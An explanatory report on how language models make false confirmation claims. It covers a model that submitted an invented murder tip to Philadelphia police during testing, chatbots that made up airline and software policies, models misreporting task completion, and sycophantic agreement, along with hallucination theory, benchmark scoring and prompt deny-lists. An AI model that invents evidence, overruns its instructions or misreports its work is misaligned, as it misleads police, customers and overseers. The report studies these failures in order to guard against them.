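# Checking factual claims in language model output when a false confirmation or match can cause serious harm

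## What a false confirmation is and how it causes harm

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Organisations use these models to read records and to draft notes, answers and reports about them. Much of this output is description, such as a date of birth copied from a form or a summary of a complaint. Some of it presents a question as settled, for example by stating that two records belong to one person, that a document exists, that a rule applies or that a payment has gone out. Such a statement is a confirmation claim.

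A confirmation claim can be false, because the two records belong to different people, or unsupported, because the model's evidence does not establish it, even if it happens to be true. A plausible claim with either fault is usually called a hallucination, but usage varies. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers in the United States, defined hallucinations in its 2026 oversight report as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual. That definition would probably exclude lucky guesses, unsupported claims that happen to be true, which are important in the rest of this report.

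### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about a murder through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information on unsolved killings. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip, whose text appears in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, began "I may have information regarding this case", recalled "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

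There was no witness. The page also described no suspect, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Search Engine Journal's account of Anthropic's 9 October report. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site relaying the Philadelphia station 6abc, reports the same. A claim of a match requires two things to compare, and the model had neither.

Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". They also did not address whether the text the model entered in a form had to be true. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report, says the model was told to fill in forms but stop before the last step. Search Engine Journal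 attributes that instruction to a separate evaluation of the same model, which fits Anthropic's quoted wording. If Search Engine Journal is right, as seems likely, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke no instruction when it invented a witness statement and sent it to the police.

Based on the transcript, Anthropic interprets the model as having been creating example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis. This interpretation may well be right, but the cause made no difference to the recipient, because a tip form has no field for marking a submission as a sample. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the police department objected that an AI system had presented invented details as coming from someone who knew about a killing.

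The tip went to spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. Officials did not explain why, so we can't conclude that the filter detected a falsehood. Even if the tip had arrived, staff would normally have reviewed it before forwarding it for investigation, according to UA.News.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The department then searched its tip records and found the entry. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic identified most of the cases in its report by reviewing old transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other tests with possible internet access, according to a passage of the report in PJ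 Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic described the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for this tip. But the impact was small because a spam filter at the end of the process, outside the company's control, caught the message for unknown reasons.

### Four kinds of confirmation claim

The Philadelphia tip contained a claim of identity or match, which is a claim that a person seen is the person described, or that a customer is the person on a list. Three other kinds of claim can settle a question in the same way. They differ mainly in where someone would have to look to check them.

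A false confirmation can concern whether a record or source exists. In 2025, in the copyright case *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a declaration by an Anthropic data scientist cited an article that nobody could find under the title given. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the explanation from Anthropic's lawyers. A lawyer had given Claude the link to a real article in *The American Statistician* and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual citation check missed the error, along with some wording errors that had entered other citations in the same way. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for this kind of fault, but this case was mild because the article existed and, according to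 the lawyers, supported the testimony. Because most of the citation was correct, a reader who tested the link would have reached a real article and might have stopped there.

The best-known harm from false claims that a rule or policy exists has been in customer service. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such retroactive policy and refused his claim. It then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

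PYMNTS sets a second policy case, which did not involve a court, beside Moffatt's. In April 2025, a support bot called Sam at the coding-software company Cursor told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The bot had made the policy up. Users shared the news on Hacker News and Reddit before Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected it, saying, "We have no such policy." The loss in Moffatt's case fell on him alone, but an invented policy can also spread, because every other customer has reason to think the rule applies to them too.

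The remaining kind is a false claim that an action is complete, such as that a refund has gone out, an alert has been filed or a backup has run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists, among the company's regular tests, whether models "conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from completing a task". OpenAI often builds such tests after identifying a failure in a model, so this one suggests a known problem, though the list gives no rate. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a completed action as unfinished. In the evaluation where Claude Haiku 4.5 had orders to stop before the final submission, it submitted several forms by mistake, apparently because it assumed another confirmation page would follow.

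Each kind of claim can usually be checked against a record, such as an airline's fare rules or, for a refund, a payments log. The database or log that an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact is its system of record for that fact. Claims of identity are harder to check, because often no system of record holds the answer and someone has to infer it from two incomplete descriptions.

### True, supported and confidently worded

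In this invented example, a bank must not do business with anyone on a sanctions list, a government's register of people and organisations under financial restrictions. The bank's software picks out customers who resemble an entry on the list, and a language model reads the two records and drafts a note. The bank handles 20,000 of these comparisons a year. One customer is Ana Costa, born in 1984, and one entry on the list reads "A. Costa, born 1984". The model writes "Confirmed match" in its draft note.

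The surname and year match, and the initial fits Ana, but it fits Alberto, Alice and António equally well. The records don't show how many people called A. Costa were born in 1984, or how many of them bank here. That is a question of base rates, meaning the share of cases, before any testing, in which the condition sought is present. These two records alone can establish only that Ana Costa might be the listed person.

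People tend to confuse the truth, support and confidence of a draft like this one. Truth depends on who the listed person is. Support is how well the evidence the model had backs the claim. Confidence is how certain the wording sounds, and a model can produce confident wording with any evidence or none. The table below shows variations of the invented case. In every row, the underlying claim is that the two records describe the same person.

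| Draft | Invented circumstances | True | Supported | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably the same person" | Only the surname, initial and year agree; Ana Costa happens to be the listed person | Yes | No | No |
| "This appears to be the same person" | Both records carry one passport number, which the bank accepts as proof, but a clerk typed it into the wrong entry | No | Yes | No |
| "Confirmed match" | Only the surname, initial and year agree; the listed person is Alberto Costa | No | No | Yes |
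| "Confirmed match" | Only the surname, initial and year agree; Ana Costa happens to be the listed person | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three rows each show one property without the other two. The last row is the lucky guess, which is the most likely to mislead an auditor. The model had the same evidence when Alberto was on the list as when Ana was, and it wrote the same two words. One draft was right and the other wrong because of facts the model had not read. If the bank scores its assistant only by how cases turn out, it will record the lucky draft as a success and learn to trust the habit that also produces the wrong one.

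The passport row shows a different weakness. Anyone who compares that draft with the records will correctly pass it, because the records support it. The error is in the list entry, so checking the model's output against its evidence will not reveal it.

Softer wording changes only the last column. A surname, an initial and a year cannot establish even "probably the same person", and a hurried reader may treat "probably" much like "confirmed". The Philadelphia tip began with "I may have information" but then asserted a memory without qualification.

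A better draft for Ana Costa would be: "The surname and birth year agree. The list entry gives only an initial. These records do not settle whether this is the same person." This is an abstention, an answer that the evidence does not settle the question. Each sentence is true, supported and worded without hesitation, and an analyst can see from the draft that the next step is to ask for a full first name or a complete date of birth.

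### From a wrong sentence to a wrong act

Suppose the model had instead made an ordinary mistake and written that Ana Costa opened her account in 2016, when she opened it in 2019. That is also a hallucination, but the analyst who reads the note still has to decide whether she is the listed person, and may well open the file and notice the wrong year. A note that says "confirmed match" leaves the analyst nothing to decide. It implies that somebody has already made the comparison, so repeating it would look like duplicate work. If a program processes the note instead, and it freezes an account whenever a status field contains "confirmed", it will do so regardless of the evidence.

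A false confirmation can also stay on file without the evidence behind it. A colleague who opens Ana Costa's file next year may find "confirmed match" in the history but neither of the two records that were compared, and will have no reason to suspect that the match was based only on a surname, an initial and a year. Customers are in an even weaker position because, as PYMNTS observes, an invented policy that comes through a company's own support channel looks the same as a real one. Moffatt had asked the airline itself, and few people would think to ask it again.

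Organisations employ people to catch such errors, and sometimes they do. The Philadelphia police had reviewers in place to check the tip if it had got past the spam filter. The law firm in the *Concord* case also had a manual check designed for this sort of error, but a wrong title and wrong authors still got through it into a court filing. One case can't establish how often reviewers miss errors, but it shows that a final human check doesn't guarantee they will be caught.

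The bank can make two kinds of error. If Ana Costa is not the listed person, "Confirmed match" is a false match, a statement that two records describe the same person or thing when they do not. The bank may then freeze her account, leaving her rent unpaid, and keep a suspicion on file that she cannot see. If she is the listed person and the model writes "No match", the bank has a missed match, a failure to link two records that do describe the same person or thing, and it goes on serving someone it must not serve. The bank closes the file after either answer, so "No match" needs as much support as "Confirmed match".

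Between the records and any of these outcomes lies a path with five stages:

evidence → draft → checks → reader → action

The evidence is whatever the bank's software gives the model, here two short records. The model writes its draft from this evidence. A validator is a check that runs on the draft before anyone sees it or acts on it. Some validators are plain code, such as a program that looks up a claimed refund in the payments log, or one that blocks the phrases on a deny-list (a list of words, phrases or acts that the model must not produce). Others use a second model as a support checker, which judges whether a given text supports a given claim. The reader is an analyst, a customer or another program, and the action is what the reader does next, such as freezing the account, buying the ticket or opening a line of inquiry.

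The Philadelphia tip went through most of these stages and got as far as delivery in July. The web page used as evidence did not describe a suspect, but the draft stated a match to one, and the model itself submitted the form. Anthropic later told the police that it had ended the testing process and added a further validation mechanism for future tests, which would put a check at the third stage.

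The earlier an unsupported claim is caught, the easier the mistake is to fix. Deleting two words from a draft takes almost no effort. Once the bank has frozen the account, someone has to notice the mistake, unfreeze the money, correct the file and answer Ana Costa's letters. It may take a long time for anyone to notice; in Philadelphia it took ten weeks. A bank should therefore track its leak rate, the share of all outputs that contain an unsupported claim and still pass every check. The invented bank produces one draft for each of its 20,000 comparisons a year, so a leak rate of one in a thousand would put 20 drafts containing unsupported claims in front of people who have good reason to believe them.

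## Why language models assert matches they cannot support

In the invented bank case, two things go wrong when the assistant drafts "Confirmed match" for Ana Costa. The model answers a question that the records leave open, and it answers "match" rather than "no match". The most developed explanation of the first fault is a mathematical argument by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training would produce false statements even if every training document were correct, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

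"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birth, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### Errors that begin in training

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which generates statements at roughly the frequencies found in that text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues begin with the base model and compare two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard as judging, because any model that generates statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting those to which it assigns a high enough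 probability. If this method often misjudges statements, the model must also often generate invalid ones.

The exact version needs a few symbols. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. Assume that the training text holds only valid statements. Now set the model a test in which half the statements follow the distribution of the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

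err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, and mis is the share of test statements that it misjudges. The last symbol, δ, concerns the statements that the model accepts. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and the share of the training text that they make up.

The model misjudges a statement when it rejects one from the training text or accepts an error. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so 2 × mis equals the share of training text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of the errors, it generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. The share of training text that the model rejects differs by δ from the total probability that it gives to rejected statements. Some of that probability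 belongs to rejected errors, which also count towards err. The rest belongs to rejected valid statements, which each have a probability of at most 1/|E| and so total at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives the bound 2 × mis ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would fit the training text better, and training would normally make that correction. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which means that probabilities agree with frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

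A model that had no way to learn a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the test. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound then implies that err is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true figure is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

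The bound does not apply to every model. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the same is true of one that only recites its training documents, but neither is a good model of the language as a whole, which is what pretraining aims for. A program that used a fixed database of questions and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would also make no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to the common view that it is inevitable for all language models.

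To estimate how often a base model errs on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they count the facts that appear only once in training. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If many birthdays appear once in the training text, many others probably never appear, and the model can only guess at those. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

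err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of those examples whose question is answered only once in the training data. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, with sr at 20% and 100 million examples, the terms before δ subtract about 2 percentage points and leave 18%. With only one million examples, they subtract 12 points and leave 8%, so the simple 20% rule is a good guide only when the training set is very large.

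Matching Ana Costa to a government list is like giving the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. No pattern in language reveals which A. Costa the government listed, so the model doesn't have the answer. The theorem doesn't explain why the model answers anyway, because "I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem, and a model could have learned to give it.

### How grading rewards a guess

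Post-training only partly corrects this. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods, including training on people's ratings of answers, that make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They blame the remaining guessing on how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from abstaining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right, as it does for a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

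"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing some hallucination. SWE-bench, one of the nine, runs tests on a software patch and gives no credit to a model that reports it could not fix the fault. This may encourage false reports of completed work as well as false answers.

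Their remedy is to print a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, so one error cancels nine correct answers. With t = 0 there is no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

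| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Stating the target lets a model adjust to it. If a benchmark penalises errors by an unstated amount, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on that amount, so neither can be called better in general.

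Suppose that, among the invented bank's customers who share a surname, an initial and a birth year with a list entry, 2 in 100 are the listed person (another invented figure). With no penalty, "Confirmed match" has an expected score of 0.02 and "No match" has 0.98. Grading therefore explains why a model answers at all, but here it would favour the opposite answer from the one in the draft. At t = 0.9, "No match" still scores 0.80 and beats abstaining, although the two records don't establish that answer either. This is because a confidence target depends on how likely a claim is to be true, not on whether the evidence in the file supports it. The bank would have to set t above 0.98, with a penalty of more than 49 points, before abstaining scored higher, and whether it should do so depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

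The proof shows that an incentive to guess exists, and the survey of benchmarks suggests it is widespread, but neither measures how much of a real model's guessing comes from it. Developers also train models on other signals, including ratings from people, who may penalize confident errors more than benchmarks do. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once scoring errors at zero and once penalizing them, and compare how often each version guesses on questions it can't answer.

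The meaning of "valid" differs between versions of the theory. *Innovation* (2026) uses the earlier version, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 and which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it generates something absent from Wikipedia, whether or not it is true. The 2025 argument works for any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but someone still has to decide which are valid. For "Confirmed match", that decision depends on facts about two people that appear in no training text and, in Ana Costa's case, in neither record.

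Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" ignores the size of an error. A wrong "Confirmed match" and a wrong "No match" would receive the same penalty under a single value of t, though they harm different people. They also warn that giving a model a search tool or a set of documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing decisive.

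Some graders have already changed their scoring. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, publishes the AA-Omniscience Index, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. An error therefore lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, which is the confidence rule at t = 0.5. A model that is 60% confident can still expect to raise its score by answering, but a bank would not want to freeze accounts at that level of confidence. The index also doesn't show by itself that new grading changes how developers train models.

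### Errors made with the evidence in hand

The bank's assistant doesn't have to remember anything about Ana Costa, because both records are in its prompt, but models can also make mistakes about text in their prompts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its reasoning before answering, reliably gets the right answer. The errors arise partly because models read text in chunks called tokens, for example D/EEP/SEE/K, and don't see individual letters directly. Models also read passport numbers and dates as tokens, so they can probably make the same kind of mistake when comparing two long numbers.

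Vectara, a company that sells tools for checking model output, measures a broader kind of error on its hallucination leaderboard. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them simple and half complex. The prompt includes instructions not to infer or use outside knowledge, and a fixed sentence for refusing when the text is missing or insufficient. A second model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara doesn't count refusals towards this rate. It reports a separate answer rate, so a model can't lower its hallucination rate by declining hard articles without also lowering its answer rate.

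The rate measures whether summaries are supported, not whether they are true. It counts whole summaries, so one invented detail in a summary affects the rate as much as six.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on an automated fact-checker, reports that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models also had high rates when Vectara launched the current version of the leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

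Vectara describes most of the high scorers as thinking models, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning may be part of the explanation. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-4.1 summarised texts from eight collections with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its average on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary, fell from 72.18 without reasoning to 60.89 with it. On a second measure, SummaC, it fell only from 34.13 to 33.01, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure used.

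The reasoning can also contain unsupported steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models on five sets of questions that come with a text to answer from. Unsupported statements were more common in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, and correct answers often followed reasoning that the text didn't support. At the bank, this would produce a lucky guess with a page of justification, which an analyst might find harder to dismiss than a two-word answer.

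These results are compatible with DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters. Working step by step helps a model when the answer follows from the text. Summarising under Vectara's rules requires leaving inferences out, and a model trained to draw inferences may draw them anyway. Comparing two records requires both skills, because the model has to check whether two dates agree and then report that they do without inferring anything further.

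The scoring model also affects which language model appears to be ahead. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports limitations in existing detection methods and introduces a second judge, FaithJudge, which uses human-annotated examples. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved documents.) FaithJudge's leaderboard covers question answering and the description of structured data as well as summaries. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4.1 has a rate of 11.94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.65%, the reverse of their order on the main leaderboard. An organisation that chose between those two models on a single published rate would be relying partly on that leaderboard's choice of judge and tasks.

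None of these rates applies directly to comparing two short records. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles, so the bank's rate may be lower because its inputs are short. But nobody's account depends on a single sentence in a news summary, and a model that rarely adds details when summarising news could still overstate a match quite often.

### Why the answer leans towards "match"

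If most customers who resemble a list entry are other people, a model that guessed well would usually write "no match". Often the wording of the request leads the model to assert a match instead. "Which entry on the list is this customer?" and "Summarise the evidence that Ana Costa is the listed person" both presuppose a match. The helpful response to either request as worded is to assert one, so the model has to reject the premise to give any other answer.

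The closest measurement is Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which the analyst site AIMultiple updated in August 2026. It asks 204 questions about figures that the target document doesn't contain and scores how well a model avoids making up evidence for them. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, working in several steps, so its score is not strictly comparable. The test uses long documents with a missing metric, whereas the hypothetical bank has short records and a missing identity. Still, scores vary widely between models, and even GPT-5.5's 1.9% failure rate would mean 380 invented details a year if it applied to all 20,000 of the bank's comparisons.

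A missing field can lead to the same mistake. The list entry gives only "A." for a first name, and the customer's record in the same prompt says "Ana". A program that predicts likely text is likely to complete the initial with the name it has just processed. Once the draft gives "Ana Costa" as the name on the list, the rest of the comparison looks much stronger than it is. Hobbs and Hinson describe a related slip from their own work, in which a drafted message credited an attorney with an appellate decision that he had written about but never litigated. The model had replaced his real link to the case with the more usual one between an attorney and a case. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked the message before it went out.

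An answer format can rule out the correct response. If the bank's software accepts only "match" or "no match", the model has to assert something that its evidence can't settle. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt, where opt is the lowest rate of misjudgement that any model of the given type could achieve in the yes-or-no test described above. With two choices, the error rate is therefore at least opt.

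Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". But the model predicts the next word only from "out of", so it cannot distinguish the two sentences. If they are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The bank's assistant has the same problem with Ana and Alberto Costa. The information that distinguishes them is outside the prompt, a situation that Kalai and colleagues exclude from their definition of error, but any fixed answer to two indistinguishable cases is still wrong in one of them.

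It is less clear how much a two-way format raises the number of false matches in practice. JurisTech (2026), a financial-software vendor, reports from its own benchmark that under a neutral prompt a model may simply pick an answer that satisfies the format. An instruction to answer truthfully made some models more likely to flag missing information, but it made GLM 5.1 less reliable, and MiMo V2.5 Pro was in the worst category with or without it. These results come from one vendor and cover particular models and prompts, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. They do suggest that a bank should test the format and the instruction together on the model it intends to use.

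The user's own opinion can also lead a model to assert a match. An analyst may type "This looks like our man, please confirm" above the two records. The remark adds no evidence, since the analyst has seen the same surname, initial and year as the model, but it makes "Confirmed match" a more likely continuation. People who rate answers during post-training probably prefer, on average, answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings would then reward agreement. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. HALC-Bench gives no rate for this pressure, and its figures for missing metrics shouldn't be used as a substitute. A bank can measure the effect on its own model by running the same pairs of records with the remark, without it and with the opposite remark. The evidence stays the same, so any change in the share of "match" answers comes from the user's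 opinion.

### What confident wording indicates

DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew, yet it gave each of the three birthdays as a bare date, with no sign of doubt. Its wording was no guide to accuracy. The disagreement between its answers was more informative, and several detection methods use this by asking a model related questions and treating conflicting answers as a warning. These methods work less well when there are only two possible answers and the prompt pushes the model toward one. If the question presupposes a match, ten attempts may all return "match" because they share the same prompt.

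Models do carry some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compare the probability the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice test with how often that option was right. The two agreed closely before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and visibly less well afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, and the charts cover only probabilities for the letters A to D, which a developer can read from inside the system but a user who sees only the model's words cannot. The charts do not show that "confirmed" goes with a higher probability than "probably", and a model can learn from its training text that sanctions notes normally sound certain.

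An auditor can check whether a model's caution is meaningful by testing its behaviour instead of relying on its wording. The auditor gives the model the same questions under several stated confidence targets, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and compares how many it answers and how many of those answers are right. As the target rises, a well-calibrated model should abstain more often, and the share of its answers that are right should exceed the target. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

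The auditor at the invented bank would use pairs of records already known to match or not to match. If the assistant writes "Confirmed match" on the same pairs whether the stated target is 0.5 or 0.9, the target has had no effect, and the bank has no reason to read a probability into the word "confirmed". Even a good result would describe only a group of cases. If 92 out of 100 such drafts are right, the wording of the draft about Ana Costa doesn't show whether it is one of the 92 or one of the eight that are wrong.

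## Deciding what the model may say and forbidding the rest in the prompt

Confident wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is right, so a builder has to decide in advance which claims the model may make. The builder can do this with a claim inventory, which lists every claim the system could make, the evidence each one requires, and the person or program that may make it. A builder can compile one by reading a few hundred old notes and writing down each kind of sentence that would change what a reader does next. The table gives part of an inventory for the invented bank.

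| Claim | Evidence required | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| "The birth years agree" | Both field values | The model |
| "The list entry gives no full first name" | The complete list entry, retrieved without an error | The model |
| "Bank policy requires a second identifier" | The numbered clause in the current policy | The model, quoting the clause |
| "The account is frozen" | A log entry with the account number and time | A program that reads the log |
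| "These records do not settle whether this is the same person" | The finished comparison of fields | The model |
| "The customer is the listed person" | Identifying evidence that the bank's rules accept | A named analyst |
| "The customer is not the listed person" | Identifying evidence that the bank's rules accept | A named analyst |

The evidence column takes the most thought. A claim that something is absent needs the whole record, because an entry cut short during retrieval would look the same as one with an empty field. "The account is frozen" needs a log entry, because the model's request to freeze the account may have failed or may be waiting for approval.

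The builder also has to define "agree". The invented bank treats a shortened value as missing. If it counted "A." and "Ana" as agreeing, the note would list three agreements, and a hurried analyst might take that for a strong case. Permission to make certain claims also doesn't allow the model to infer a larger one from them. If a draft reads "the surname and birth year agree, so this is our customer", the part after "so" has to go, because only an analyst may claim that the person is the customer.

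An inventory allows the model to say only what is listed, while a deny-list allows anything that isn't.

### Two versions of the instruction

The builder now has to turn the inventory into a prompt. A deny-list for the invented bank could be one sentence:

> Do not write "confirmed match", "positively identified" or "is the same person".

A positive alternative describes the note that the bank wants:

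> For each of surname, first name, year of birth and passport number, write the value from both records. Then write "agree" if both values are complete and equal, "conflict" if they are complete and different, or "missing" if either is absent or shortened. Let the analyst decide whether the records describe the same person.

For Ana Costa, the second instruction should produce "agree" for the surname and birth year and "missing" for the first name and passport number.

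The deny-list is meant to remove phrases that would make an analyst stop looking or a program freeze an account, but it doesn't change the task. If the prompt asks which list entry refers to the customer, the model still has to answer that question. The positive version changes the task to one that the two records contain enough information to complete. It also shows the analyst both values, so they can see that the entry has "A." and not "Ana". The note can still be wrong, because the model can miscopy a value or add a verdict at the end.

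### How often a ban on a word fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the effect of directly banning a word in prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". There were 500 each of idioms, facts, common-sense statements, descriptive sentences and surreal sentences. Rana ran every prompt with and without an instruction not to use the expected word anywhere in the answer. With the ban, the model answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 samples.

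Rana also measured how likely the model was to give the forbidden word when nothing forbade it. This probability, P₀, is called semantic pressure. The chance of a violation rose with it, roughly along the curve

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. The curve gives about 5% for a word that the model would never have used and 45% for one it would always have used. In the actual samples, violations rose from 5% where P₀ was below 0.2 to 44% where it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

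Rana's averages imply that the ban still lowered the forbidden word's probability by about 56 percentage points on the hard prompts, where P₀ was at least 0.8. Where P₀ was below 0.2, they imply a slight rise, of under one or just over one point. Banning a word that the model rarely uses may therefore achieve nothing or do a little harm.

The invented bank can estimate how inclined the model is to use each banned phrase by running a few hundred comparisons without the deny-list and counting how often the phrase appears. If "confirmed match" appears in most drafts, the bank should expect the ban to fail fairly often. The bank can probably leave "positively identified" out of the prompt if it never appears.

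### Where the suppression fails

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to an internal state that the model uses to predict the next word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used the logit lens to see at which layer the forbidden word emerged. This technique converts the state after any layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

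The forbidden word had almost no probability through layer 21, with or without the ban, and emerged in layers 22 to 27. Among the prompts with the highest pressure, the ban lowered the word's final probability from 0.94 to 0.86 where it failed and from 0.93 to 0.22 where it worked.

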